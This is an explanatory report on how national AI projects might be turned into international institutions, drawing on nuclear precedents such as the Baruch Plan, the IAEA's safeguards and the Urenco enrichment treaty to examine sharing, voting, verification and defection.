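# Turning national AI projects into international institutions: precedents and design

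## What it would mean to internationalise a national AI project

To internationalise a national AI project is to transfer some of its ownership, control or oversight to a body that answers to several governments. A national AI project here means a programme that one state runs, owns or directs and that aims to build the most capable AI, though companies under contract may do most of the building. This transfer is called conversion. The leading state is the one whose programme is ahead when the governments agree to a conversion, and it has the least obvious reason to agree.

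Governments have had to decide whether to share atomic energy, uranium enrichment, communications satellites and space stations with other countries, and they have sometimes refused. The proposals for AI mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that writers define differently. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from a research group, defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, which is a stricter definition than many people use. The note counts a project as international when the governments of several countries sponsor it and have a meaningful part in overseeing it, so an American company would not qualify just by having foreign shareholders.

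### Models, weights and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer gathers a large collection of text, images or other data and runs a training program, which gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model performs well. Compute can mean the chips and data centres used to train and run models, or the amount of calculation the chips perform. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into development, when training uses the most compute, and deployment, when many copies of the finished model can run at once. The other technical inputs are data and algorithms, and all three depend on skilled people.

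A conversion would mainly have to move or share weights and chips. The weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. A government that gives the weights to a partner keeps its own copy but cannot really take the partner's back. Chips are physical, and Sastry and colleagues argue that this makes compute an especially good point of control: large clusters draw so much power that they are hard to hide, their owners can shut other people out, the amount of calculation is easy to measure, and a handful of firms dominate key steps in making the chips. Physical chips also create a problem between partners, because the host state, where the shared facilities stand, can always send in its police to take control of them.

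Giving a partner the model weights once would not keep it level with the national project for long. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) cites estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that rate holds, a partner that received only the best weights of 2026 would, by 2028, have a model that many others could afford to train. To stay level, it would need a share in the next training run, which requires compute.

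Having more chips does not by itself put a project ahead either. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, roughly estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. It estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used less than a hundredth of that to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch's index of capabilities, against 147 for Grok 4. General progress in methods over those four months probably explains some of this, but a good part of what puts a project ahead is know-how, which its staff can take with them if they leave.

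### Who holds frontier AI in late 2026

Companies hold frontier AI, and the leading ones are American. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The chips belong to a somewhat different set of firms. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI's compute comes primarily from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Amazon and Google. A government that took over Anthropic would acquire model weights, staff and rental contracts, while one that took over Google would also acquire data centres, along with search and advertising businesses it presumably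 would not want. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the top developers do not use most of the world's AI compute, although their share is growing.

AI chips are not always located in their owners' home country, since American firms also build data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The US government therefore has jurisdiction over most of the world's AI chips, but companies own them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that companies' share of total AI supercomputer performance grew rapidly as the share held by governments and universities fell. The United States also depends on others for the hardware. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading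 AI chip.

Chinese developers are some months behind American ones, and the size of the gap depends on the test. On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and estimated that it was about eight months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills. It reports a gap of four to seven months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

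In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, and some observers concluded that the gap had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding, which produces what users see on a web page. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was less favourable. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. On 41 tasks that asked for working attacks on browser software, it never achieved the most severe kind of break-in, which the best models achieved about 20 times. A model can match its rivals on everyday commercial work and still fall well short on the hardest security tasks, which matter more to governments concerned with strategic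 advantage. The safest assumption for a bargain among states is that America leads by months, which is too short a lead for it to feel secure.

China's AI industry is also spread across many companies. Gul counts dozens with competitive models, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Huawei and even Meituan, a food-delivery firm that trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. A Chinese national project would have to bring these companies together or choose among them. Many of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, whereas the strongest American models are closed and outsiders can use them only through an interface the developer controls. An agreement could not place a model under international control once its weights are public, so it could cover only that model's successors.

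A government would first have to form a national AI project. It could build its own laboratory, take over a company, or contract with one. Forethought's note favours contracts, with Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) as possible contractors. Internationalising the project would then take two steps, from company to state and from one state to several, unless the governments signed with the company jointly from the start. One reason to be careful when comparing such a project with the atomic bomb project is that the bomb's builders already worked for a government.

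### Four things that governments can share

People who call for AI to be "shared" internationally may mean different things. Governments can share information, as Britain and the United States did when their joint test of Kimi K3 gave both the same findings about a model neither had built. They can share the benefits, for instance by giving poorer countries cheap access to a model or part of the profits. They can share oversight by letting foreign inspectors check a model's safety tests before release. They can also share control of development itself by letting a board of several governments decide by vote whether a training run goes ahead.

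A country can have access, information or control without having the others. Cheap access through a developer's interface benefits a country only until the developer closes the interface. Inspectors may learn that a training run is dangerous but have no power to stop it. Even sharing information carries risks for the leading state, since Sastry and colleagues list leaks of strategic and commercial secrets among the risks of monitoring compute. The leading state will find control hardest to give up, and a conversion that leaves its control untouched may give other countries little more than a customer agreement.

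A body that builds AI also differs from one that only inspects it or sets standards. The builder needs chips, weights, researchers and an enormous budget, while an inspectorate leaves the assets where they are and needs a right of entry and enough competent people to use it. Ho and colleagues similarly put research, development and the spread of technology in one group of functions, and rule-making and enforcement in another. Their model for the second group, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, has precedents in the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Their model for joint research on AI safety is CERN, the European physics laboratory.

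The 2023 paper also expresses more confidence in inspection than in joint development where rivalry between states is the problem. In its chart of functions and goals, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips both get a "yes" for managing geopolitical risk, while developing frontier AI together gets a "maybe". The paper surveys these options without testing them, and both approaches have difficulties. States may decline to join an inspection regime, and its standards may fall behind the technology. A body that spreads advanced AI has to deal with the same model having both civilian and military uses.

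The two kinds of body can also need each other. Under Forethought's proposal, members would stop training frontier models outside the common project. Somebody would have to check that they had stopped, so a body with a monopoly on building them would also need an inspector. Sastry and colleagues mention one tool for this, an international registry of AI chips.

### Motives, worries and five questions

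Supporters of internationalising a national project argue mainly that states that build together would have less reason to race each other and cut corners on safety, that no single government would have sole control of a very powerful technology, and that countries outside the leading state would have a firmer claim on the benefits. The standard worries are that a committee of governments would be slow, that more participants would mean more chances for secrets to leak, and that one central project would concentrate too much power.

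Power appears on both lists because the effect of an international project depends on what it replaces. In Forethought's comparison, an international project spreads power more widely than a project run by the US government alone, but concentrates it more than regulated private companies would. The effect on security also depends on the alternative. Involving more governments makes secrets harder to keep than in a purely American project, but any government involvement may protect the model weights better than companies do on their own.

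Past cases provide some evidence on these points, though they include projects as different as a uranium plant and a space station. Asking the same five questions about each case makes them comparable.

1. Why did the leading state share? It could usually have carried on alone. If it shared because it needed foreign money or foreign territory, the case says little about a state that needs neither.

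2. Who could outvote whom? Many international bodies use weighted voting, in which members' votes differ in size, for example by investment or use. Important decisions often require a supermajority, a set share of votes above one half, such as two thirds. The arithmetic matters: a member with 40% of the votes can pass nothing alone, yet it can block anything that needs two thirds. Founding members, the states that negotiated the original agreement, may hold special rights on top of their votes.

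3. What technology was shared? Partners may receive a service, a machine or the knowledge of how to build the machine. With AI the equivalents are access through an interface, a copy of the weights, and the methods and compute for training the next model.

4. What stopped defection? A member defects when it breaks the rules or walks off with the common assets, and the host state is best placed to do so. One answer is safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether anyone is diverting material or equipment to forbidden uses. Another is to divide the work so that no member can run the whole system by itself.

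5. How did it end? Some arrangements begin with an interim agreement, a first treaty that the parties mean to replace with a renegotiated, definitive one. The leading state's share of the votes may look quite different after the second negotiation, when its partners have had some years to catch up.

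## The atomic bomb: from the Baruch Plan to the International Atomic Energy Agency

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. In 1946 the US Congress largely cut off the country's secret wartime partnership with Britain and Canada. That same year the United States presented the Baruch Plan, a proposal to put atomic energy under a United Nations agency, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. In 1953 President Eisenhower made a smaller offer that led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advocates of international AI oversight often take as a model.

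### A partnership that Congress had not approved

Britain was initially ahead of the United States in work on the atomic bomb. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a moderate amount of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would make a powerful bomb. Andrew Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* says that by September 1941 Britain had become the first state to decide to acquire one. Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and were unenthusiastic. A year later the Americans had the Manhattan Project, their army-run bomb programme, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled men for even a pilot plant to separate uranium. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, called Britain's early research "a dwindling asset". By then the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists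 join their project.

Roosevelt and Churchill ended the standoff with the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). They agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell others about it without each other's consent. Because the United States was paying for most of the production, Britain also agreed to let the American president decide its share of any commercial benefits after the war.

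The agreement set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian. The committee agreed the programme of work, allocated scarce materials and settled questions about what the agreement meant. It had no voting rule, and the governments kept control of it. Its members and their immediate advisers could exchange information about everything, and scientists could do so with colleagues working on the same research. Britain would later need information about the design, construction and operation of large plants, but the partners would exchange this only where the committee approved it case by case.

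In September 1944 the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's family home, and agreed that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Brown writes that Roosevelt, who died seven months later, told no member of his government about this second paper.

In November 1945 his successor, Truman, signed a short memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers calling for "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later account by the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, Arneson, describes what followed. Britain was planning reactors to make plutonium, the other material used in bombs, and asked for help. The American committee members answered that a new agreement would have to go on the UN's public register and might upset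 the talks there on international control. They also doubted that it was wise to help build such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. Prime Minister Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated readily on uranium ore, which benefited them, but much less on matters that benefited Britain. Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant anything more.

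Congress then passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, often called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. Section 10 barred any exchange of information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. Another section forbade the new Atomic Energy Commission to give any foreign government fissionable material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. People who passed secrets abroad intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. An international arrangement could override the Act only if it was made after the Act and was either a treaty approved by the Senate or an agreement "hereafter approved by the Congress". The wartime papers did not qualify, because they predated the Act and neither the Senate nor Congress as a whole had approved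 them.

Churchill thought Congress would have acted differently had it known about these agreements. He read out the Quebec terms in the House of Commons in April 1954, and Hansard (1954), the official record of debates, quotes him recalling what Senator McMahon had told him privately: "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act." McMahon had also said publicly that nobody disclosed the agreements to his committee while it was drafting the law. Attlee, by then in opposition, replied that the Truman administration had been ready to cooperate but the Act had prevented it. He asked how he could have known that the administration had not informed its own senators.

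McMahon's public statement is good evidence that his committee did not know about the wartime terms. His private remark is weaker evidence that the law would have been different, since it was reported by Churchill, who was defending his own record. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had broken in February 1946, while the bill was before Congress, and Brown describes how the section on the "dissemination" of information became one on its "control". Congress also disliked the wartime terms when it learned of them in 1947, a date that the International Churchill Society (2013) also gives. The terms gave Britain a say over the use of American bombs, and under a 1946 arrangement Britain was taking half the available uranium ore while the American programme ran short. According to a paper in Churchill's archive, catalogued by the University of Cambridge, the Americans wanted to drop one clause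 because Congress had not known of it and the president had no power to agree to it. Earlier disclosure might have produced a milder law, but it could also have ended the British veto sooner.

The British government had also kept the agreement from Parliament. Churchill told the Commons that it was too secret to reveal, so "the question of ratification did not arise here or in the United States" (Hansard, 13 April 1954).

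Britain still had uranium ore to bargain with. In January 1948 the three governments replaced the Quebec Agreement with a looser understanding. The United States got most of the uranium, and Britain lost its right of consent. In return the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as their laws allowed. Arneson admits that the Americans were more restrictive than Britain would have liked, and calls the 1946 Act the "inhibiting factor". In 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a senior scientist in Britain's atomic programme, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, which ended the remaining prospect of a joint programme. Congress loosened the rules slightly with *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed some secret data to go abroad if the president made a determination and Congress's atomic energy committee was informed.

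Britain regained full cooperation with the United States by becoming a nuclear power. It secretly began a bomb programme in January 1947, after Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin argued that it could not accept an American monopoly, and tested a bomb in October 1952. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which made the Americans suddenly feel vulnerable. Britain and the United States signed a durable agreement in 1958. The rule that had shut Britain out survives in amended form in *42 USC 2161*, a section of the US Code that bars exchanges of secret atomic data unless another section authorises them.

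A president's signature therefore gave a junior partner little protection once Congress legislated without regard to it. Britain had contributed its scientists early and received promises that depended on the goodwill of two men, and one of them died. A partner in a national AI project would be wise to get the legislature's approval before contributing anything it cannot take back.

### The plan for an Atomic Development Authority

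Meanwhile American officials were considering whether to share the technology with everyone, including the Soviet Union. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) is the fullest account of these plans written with AI in mind. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to approach Moscow before the bomb was ready. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. In November 1945 Bush proposed a plan with three stages. Countries would share basic science, then open their facilities to inspection, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. In December Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission to study the question.

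The State Department's detailed plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, was named after two officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, drafted most of it. His group thought that inspection alone would not be enough. If countries kept their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would constantly have to distinguish peaceful work from preparations for a bomb. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN that would own and run every mine, refinery and plant producing fissionable material. It would also do research, including on weapons, to keep up with the field. Countries could still run power stations and do peaceful research under its licence and inspection.

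The proposal was to spread the Authority's plants among countries in a "strategic balance", to limit what any host state could seize if the system collapsed.

Their line between safe activities left to nations and dangerous ones reserved for the Authority also depended on a technical idea that turned out to be wrong. The Authority would supply power stations with "denatured" fuel, mixed with another form of the same element that was supposed to make it useless for bombs. The report conceded that a country with enough skill and equipment could remove the additive. Other scientists criticised the idea within weeks of publication, and it has not proved workable since.

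Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and rewrote parts of it. He opened his speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946 with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a rival plan.

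| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the dangerous plants | The Authority owns all mines, refineries and production plants | The Authority owns or manages only what endangers world security; private firms can mine and refine | Each state keeps its own and promises not to make or use bombs |
| First step | States exchange information about their facilities in stages | States submit to a survey of their raw materials | The United States destroys its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |
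| When America disarms | At the end, on no fixed date | After the Authority is working | At the start |
| Answer to violations | Openness, and a balance of plants among countries | Swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | Penalties under each state's own law; the veto stays |

Baruch's most visible change was to abolish the veto on atomic matters. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block its decisions, and Baruch wanted to prevent them from using that power to escape punishment. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the earlier report relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

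The order of the stages did more to tilt the plan towards the United States. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union could bargain only with American ignorance of its scientific progress and its uranium. Under the plan, it would have to reveal both at once, and the Americans would then decide whether to continue, while still holding their bombs, factories and bombers. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the United States could keep making bombs through most of the process. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because America could abandon the plan after the early stages having given up very little.

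In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. No scheme could work without the Soviet Union, so the abstentions amounted to a veto. The talks dragged on, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

### Why it failed

The quarrel over the veto is not a very convincing explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure, though it is the closest to what the delegates said in public. As Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued at the time, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, regardless of the Security Council's rules. Baruch had told the American public that there must be no veto over punishing violators, which left him little room to compromise. But if he had given way, the two sides would still have disagreed about which should act first, and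 no American government would have destroyed its bombs on a promise that Soviet courts would punish Soviet violators.

The problem of stages was much harder. Any sequence would leave one side exposed for a time. Baruch's would have exposed the Soviet Union and Gromyko's the United States, and neither government could judge how long the exposure would last, because each was guessing at the other's progress. Inspection made the problem worse, because a survey thorough enough to reassure Washington would have given the US Air Force a list of targets at a time when some American generals and commentators openly favoured a preventive attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a monitoring scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without appearing to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

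Another explanation is that neither side sincerely wanted an agreement. Historians believe that Stalin was fully committed to a bomb after August 1945 and would not have accepted foreign inspectors. Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, though he was recalling events from forty years earlier. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Still, both countries continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study from the period of the first US–Soviet treaties on strategic arms, calls the plan "an early, serious attempt" at control. This seems fair to Oppenheimer's group but too generous to the administration, which by mid-1946 had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda.

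American policy was also badly informed. Many officials believed that their monopoly would last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought Soviet industry was too primitive and Soviet uranium too poor to produce a bomb soon. Secrecy kept even senior officials from knowing how few bombs their own country had. A war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when there were about seven, and Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the size of the stockpile in 1947. If the government had known how small its stockpile was and how short its lead would be, it might have tried harder to reach a deal.

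Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that more than one cause was enough to produce it. The claim holds up reasonably well when the causes are removed one at a time. Without Baruch and his position on the veto, the problem of stages would have remained. Stalin would still have wanted a bomb and no inspectors even if the Americans had had better information. Success would probably have needed several large changes at once, such as a different Soviet leader, or two sides with roughly equal forces that could disarm in step. Still, this is one case, and we can't test whether an approach to Moscow in 1944, as Bohr wanted, would have changed the outcome. For other technologies, the problems of stages and inspection are the most worrying explanations, because they would arise between any two rivals who did not trust each other, even under better leaders.

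### From a pool of uranium to a corps of inspectors

By the end of 1953 Britain had tested an atomic bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union had both exploded thermonuclear devices. On 8 December, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly, Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would store the material safely and use it for peaceful purposes in medicine, farming and electricity. The proposal avoided most of the problems that had defeated the Baruch Plan. The first contributions could be small, and countries could begin without first accepting worldwide inspection. If the contributions grew, they would gradually reduce the material available for bombs. Churchill told the Commons the following spring that an increasing part of the stockpile would pass "from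 war destruction to peace and plenty".

Congress allowed for an international pool when it rewrote US atomic law. The contents list of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, as amended to 2024, still includes section 124, "International Atomic Pool", directly after section 123, "Cooperation With Other Nations", under which the United States makes agreements with one country at a time. Bilateral agreements prevailed over the pool. The IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, came into force in July 1957 and allowed the agency to receive and lend out nuclear material, but left contributions voluntary. Supplier governments preferred to deal directly with their customers so that they could choose them and set the terms. Uranium also turned out to be more plentiful than feared, so few countries needed a pool. In one of its first transactions, in 1959, the agency arranged the supply of three tonnes of Canadian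 uranium for a Japanese research reactor, but it never became the main supplier of any nuclear material.

The agency's other task, safeguards, grew instead. At first its inspectors checked material supplied through the agency or covered by agreements between countries that had asked it to verify compliance. Their work expanded greatly under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The treaty did not require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognised (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to accept the same inspections. They have opened some civilian sites voluntarily, but their weapons programmes remain outside the system.

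Safeguards work mainly by bookkeeping. A country reports how much nuclear material each site holds, and inspectors check the reports with measurements, seals and cameras. At the end of a period they work out the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

IAEA inspectors compare the amount of nuclear material a plant should have with the amount measured there. The difference would be zero if every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken anything. The agency tries to detect in good time the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly what a first bomb might require, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. This is difficult at a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of just 0.1% amounts to 8 kilograms, so inspectors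 also have to watch the equipment and the doors. These accounts also don't cover sites that a country never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large secret nuclear programme in Iraq, and in 1997 the agency adopted an Additional Protocol that gives them wider access in countries that sign it.

The agency's Board of Governors has 35 members. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 of them, the most advanced in nuclear technology in the world or in their region, and the General Conference of all member states elects the other 22 so that each region has seats. In practice the leading nuclear states always sit on the Board. Each member has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions. The budget needs two thirds, so if all 35 vote, any 12 can block it. No state has a veto on the Board. But when the Board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement,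 its strongest step is to report the case to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto action, as the Soviet Union had wanted and Baruch had refused to accept.

The idea of a uranium pool returned on a small scale in 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million towards a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the kind that fuels power stations, if governments added $100 million. They did, and the IAEA's Board approved the plan in 2010. The IAEA owns the reserve, keeps it in Kazakhstan, and filled it in 2019 with 90 tonnes, about enough for one large reactor core. A country that meets the agency's conditions can buy from the reserve if its normal supply breaks down. This protects the buyer against a cut-off by suppliers but gives it no share in the enrichment technology. Some governments have shared ownership of enrichment through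 consortia such as Urenco.

The IAEA is a poor example of converting national programmes into an international institution. The leading states gave it some nuclear material, money and a right to inspect plants that were mostly in other countries, but they kept their own programmes. That is probably a large part of why they agreed to it and why it has lasted.

### What carries over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Few of the uses Hatz finds worthwhile involve copying an institution. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence, offers warnings, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments once took similar ones seriously. Hatz argues that these uses remain valid despite the differences between the technologies, and that when a difference explains why a nuclear policy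 would fail for AI, that is also a lesson. This is a fair defence of studying the history, but it does not help someone who wants to build an IAEA for AI, and Hatz reports that most analyses of that idea stress its limits.

Zaidi and Dafoe reach a similarly mixed conclusion. Fear of a technology can turn a radical proposal into official policy within months, as it did in 1946. But the support may be shallow, since some people back a plan only while it requires no sacrifice from them. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend that technical experts learn politics and that supporters of cooperation take seriously the risks it poses to their own side. They also think secrecy may do harm, and the 196 imaginary bombs are evidence for this.

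In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a study by Boudreaux and colleagues on the lessons of nuclear history for AI. As Hatz summarises it, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and rivals would see a similar AI plan the same way. The study contrasts this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a broad AI agreement is likely until the major powers share a view of what a stable balance would look like.

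Such a balance may be harder to find for AI. Once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little, and Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable plateau in the strategic value of AI. AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima to persuade governments that they face the same danger. But the great powers know far more about each other now than Truman and Stalin did, and their economies are less opposed.

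The comparison with safeguards breaks down most clearly over counting. The bookkeeping equation works because a kilogram of plutonium that leaves a building is missing from it. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the opening and closing stocks match and an inspector finds nothing wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that two rivals may both believe they are ahead, because AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles" and tests of what it can do are imprecise.

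Chips are more like uranium because they are physical. Hatz reports that Baker, in a 2023 study of nuclear verification, argued that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as past nuclear checks if inspectors focused on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to detect, and counting chips cannot undo a leak of model weights. Chip inspectors could still tell partners whether someone was preparing a large training run, which is more useful than trying to inventory files.

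Ownership is the other big difference. Under the 1946 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissionable material in the US and nearly all the plants that could make it, and the government had to compensate anyone whose material it took. Companies ran some of the plants under contract, but on government property and with frequent inspection. If the Soviet Union had accepted the Baruch Plan, the US government could have transferred the plants to the new Authority without shareholders' consent. A government handing over an AI project today would usually first have to obtain the weights and data centres from companies, which earn money from them in a way that nobody did from atomic energy in 1946.

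## Urenco: three national enrichment programmes put under one treaty

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to about 3–5% for most power stations or about 90% for bombs. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules gather at the wall. A plant that sells reactor fuel can make bomb material by putting the gas through more rounds.

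By the late 1960s Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany each had a centrifuge programme. They signed a treaty to combine them on 4 March 1970 in the Dutch town of Almelo. The resulting company, Urenco, still operates and has orders worth €27.3 billion, according to its *Half Year 2026 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026). The IAEA left national programmes in place, whereas Urenco's founders merged theirs, at least for commercial purposes. Urenco is therefore the closest that nuclear history comes to converting national programmes into an international institution.

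### Why they joined, and what each contribution was worth

The treaty, published in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), opens with motives all three governments shared. They expected nuclear power to grow rapidly, wanted Europe to have a substantial enrichment capacity of its own, and hoped a joint industry would help European integration.

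The three countries' motives are partly inferred. The United States then supplied most of the West's enriched uranium, and the Netherlands would have struggled to pay for a competitive industry alone. West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons, and a plant that two neighbours helped supervise would alarm people less than a purely German one. Britain already had nuclear weapons but wanted to join the European Community, and the three countries agreed to review the treaty if it joined.

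The terms suggest that no country was far enough ahead to demand more than an equal share. Each country gave the joint enterprises a free licence to its existing patents and know-how, and the enterprises would own whatever the joint research produced. An evaluation group, with one member from each country, would judge how much each country's earlier work had contributed to the first joint plant design, and set a royalty on plants that used the design. If the royalty were 3% and the company built plants worth £100 million, it would owe £3 million, and a country that had contributed half of the design would receive £1.5 million.

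The founders therefore rewarded a head start with money and kept votes equal. An AI agreement could do the same, but a leading state that values its lead more for security than for revenue would probably want something else.

### The company and the committee

Urenco's board runs the business. The three governments supervise it through a Joint Committee, where each has one representative and one vote, and the chair rotates every year. Urenco's *Governance* describes the committee as having no part in day-to-day operations, but it can issue directives that the company must carry out. Among other things, it decides on:

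- safeguards and the handling of secrets;
- any transfer of information, licences or equipment outside the three countries;
- changes to the make-up of the joint enterprises, and sites for major plants;
- research programmes that the governments jointly fund.

At first the committee also had to approve contract terms with major financial implications, until the company had built a set amount of capacity.

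Every decision of the committee must be unanimous, so any one member can block the export of centrifuge technology, which helps keep it secret. One member could also block a new plant that the other two wanted. The treaty partly offsets this by requiring the company to meet orders from customers in a member country if that country covers whatever finance the others will not provide.

Ownership is also divided equally among the three countries. The British and Dutch governments each hold a third of the shares, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, split the remaining third. Some shares have changed hands since 1971, but the Carnegie Endowment (2013) found that each country's portion had always remained one third. The German government owns no shares but has an equal vote on the Joint Committee. A government could similarly leave an AI company's ownership unchanged and still give foreign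 partners a vote on who receives the technology.

The members also promised not to exploit centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A country that wanted to start a new commercial research programme had to offer it to the joint enterprise first and wait four months for an answer. After ten years any member could leave with a year's notice, but its duties on secrecy, peaceful use and safeguards would continue until the parties agreed on replacements. This was sensible, since a member that left and returned its shares would still have the knowledge its engineers had gained.

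### The Khan theft

Each country protects the project's secrets through its own security agency, to standards all three have agreed on. A country that receives a partner's secret document can't lower the document's classification without the partner's consent. If it loses the document, or reasonably suspects a leak, it must inform the partner without delay.

In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job at FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. Within a week he visited the Almelo plant, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Nonproarchive's *Part 1* (2021), which summarises a British government file, describes how he spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge. Khan also had access to the production area, where people saw him with a writing pad, and FDO let him take documents home to translate with his wife's help. He came off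 the centrifuge project in 1975 after suspicions arose, and returned to Pakistan, where he later led its enrichment programme.

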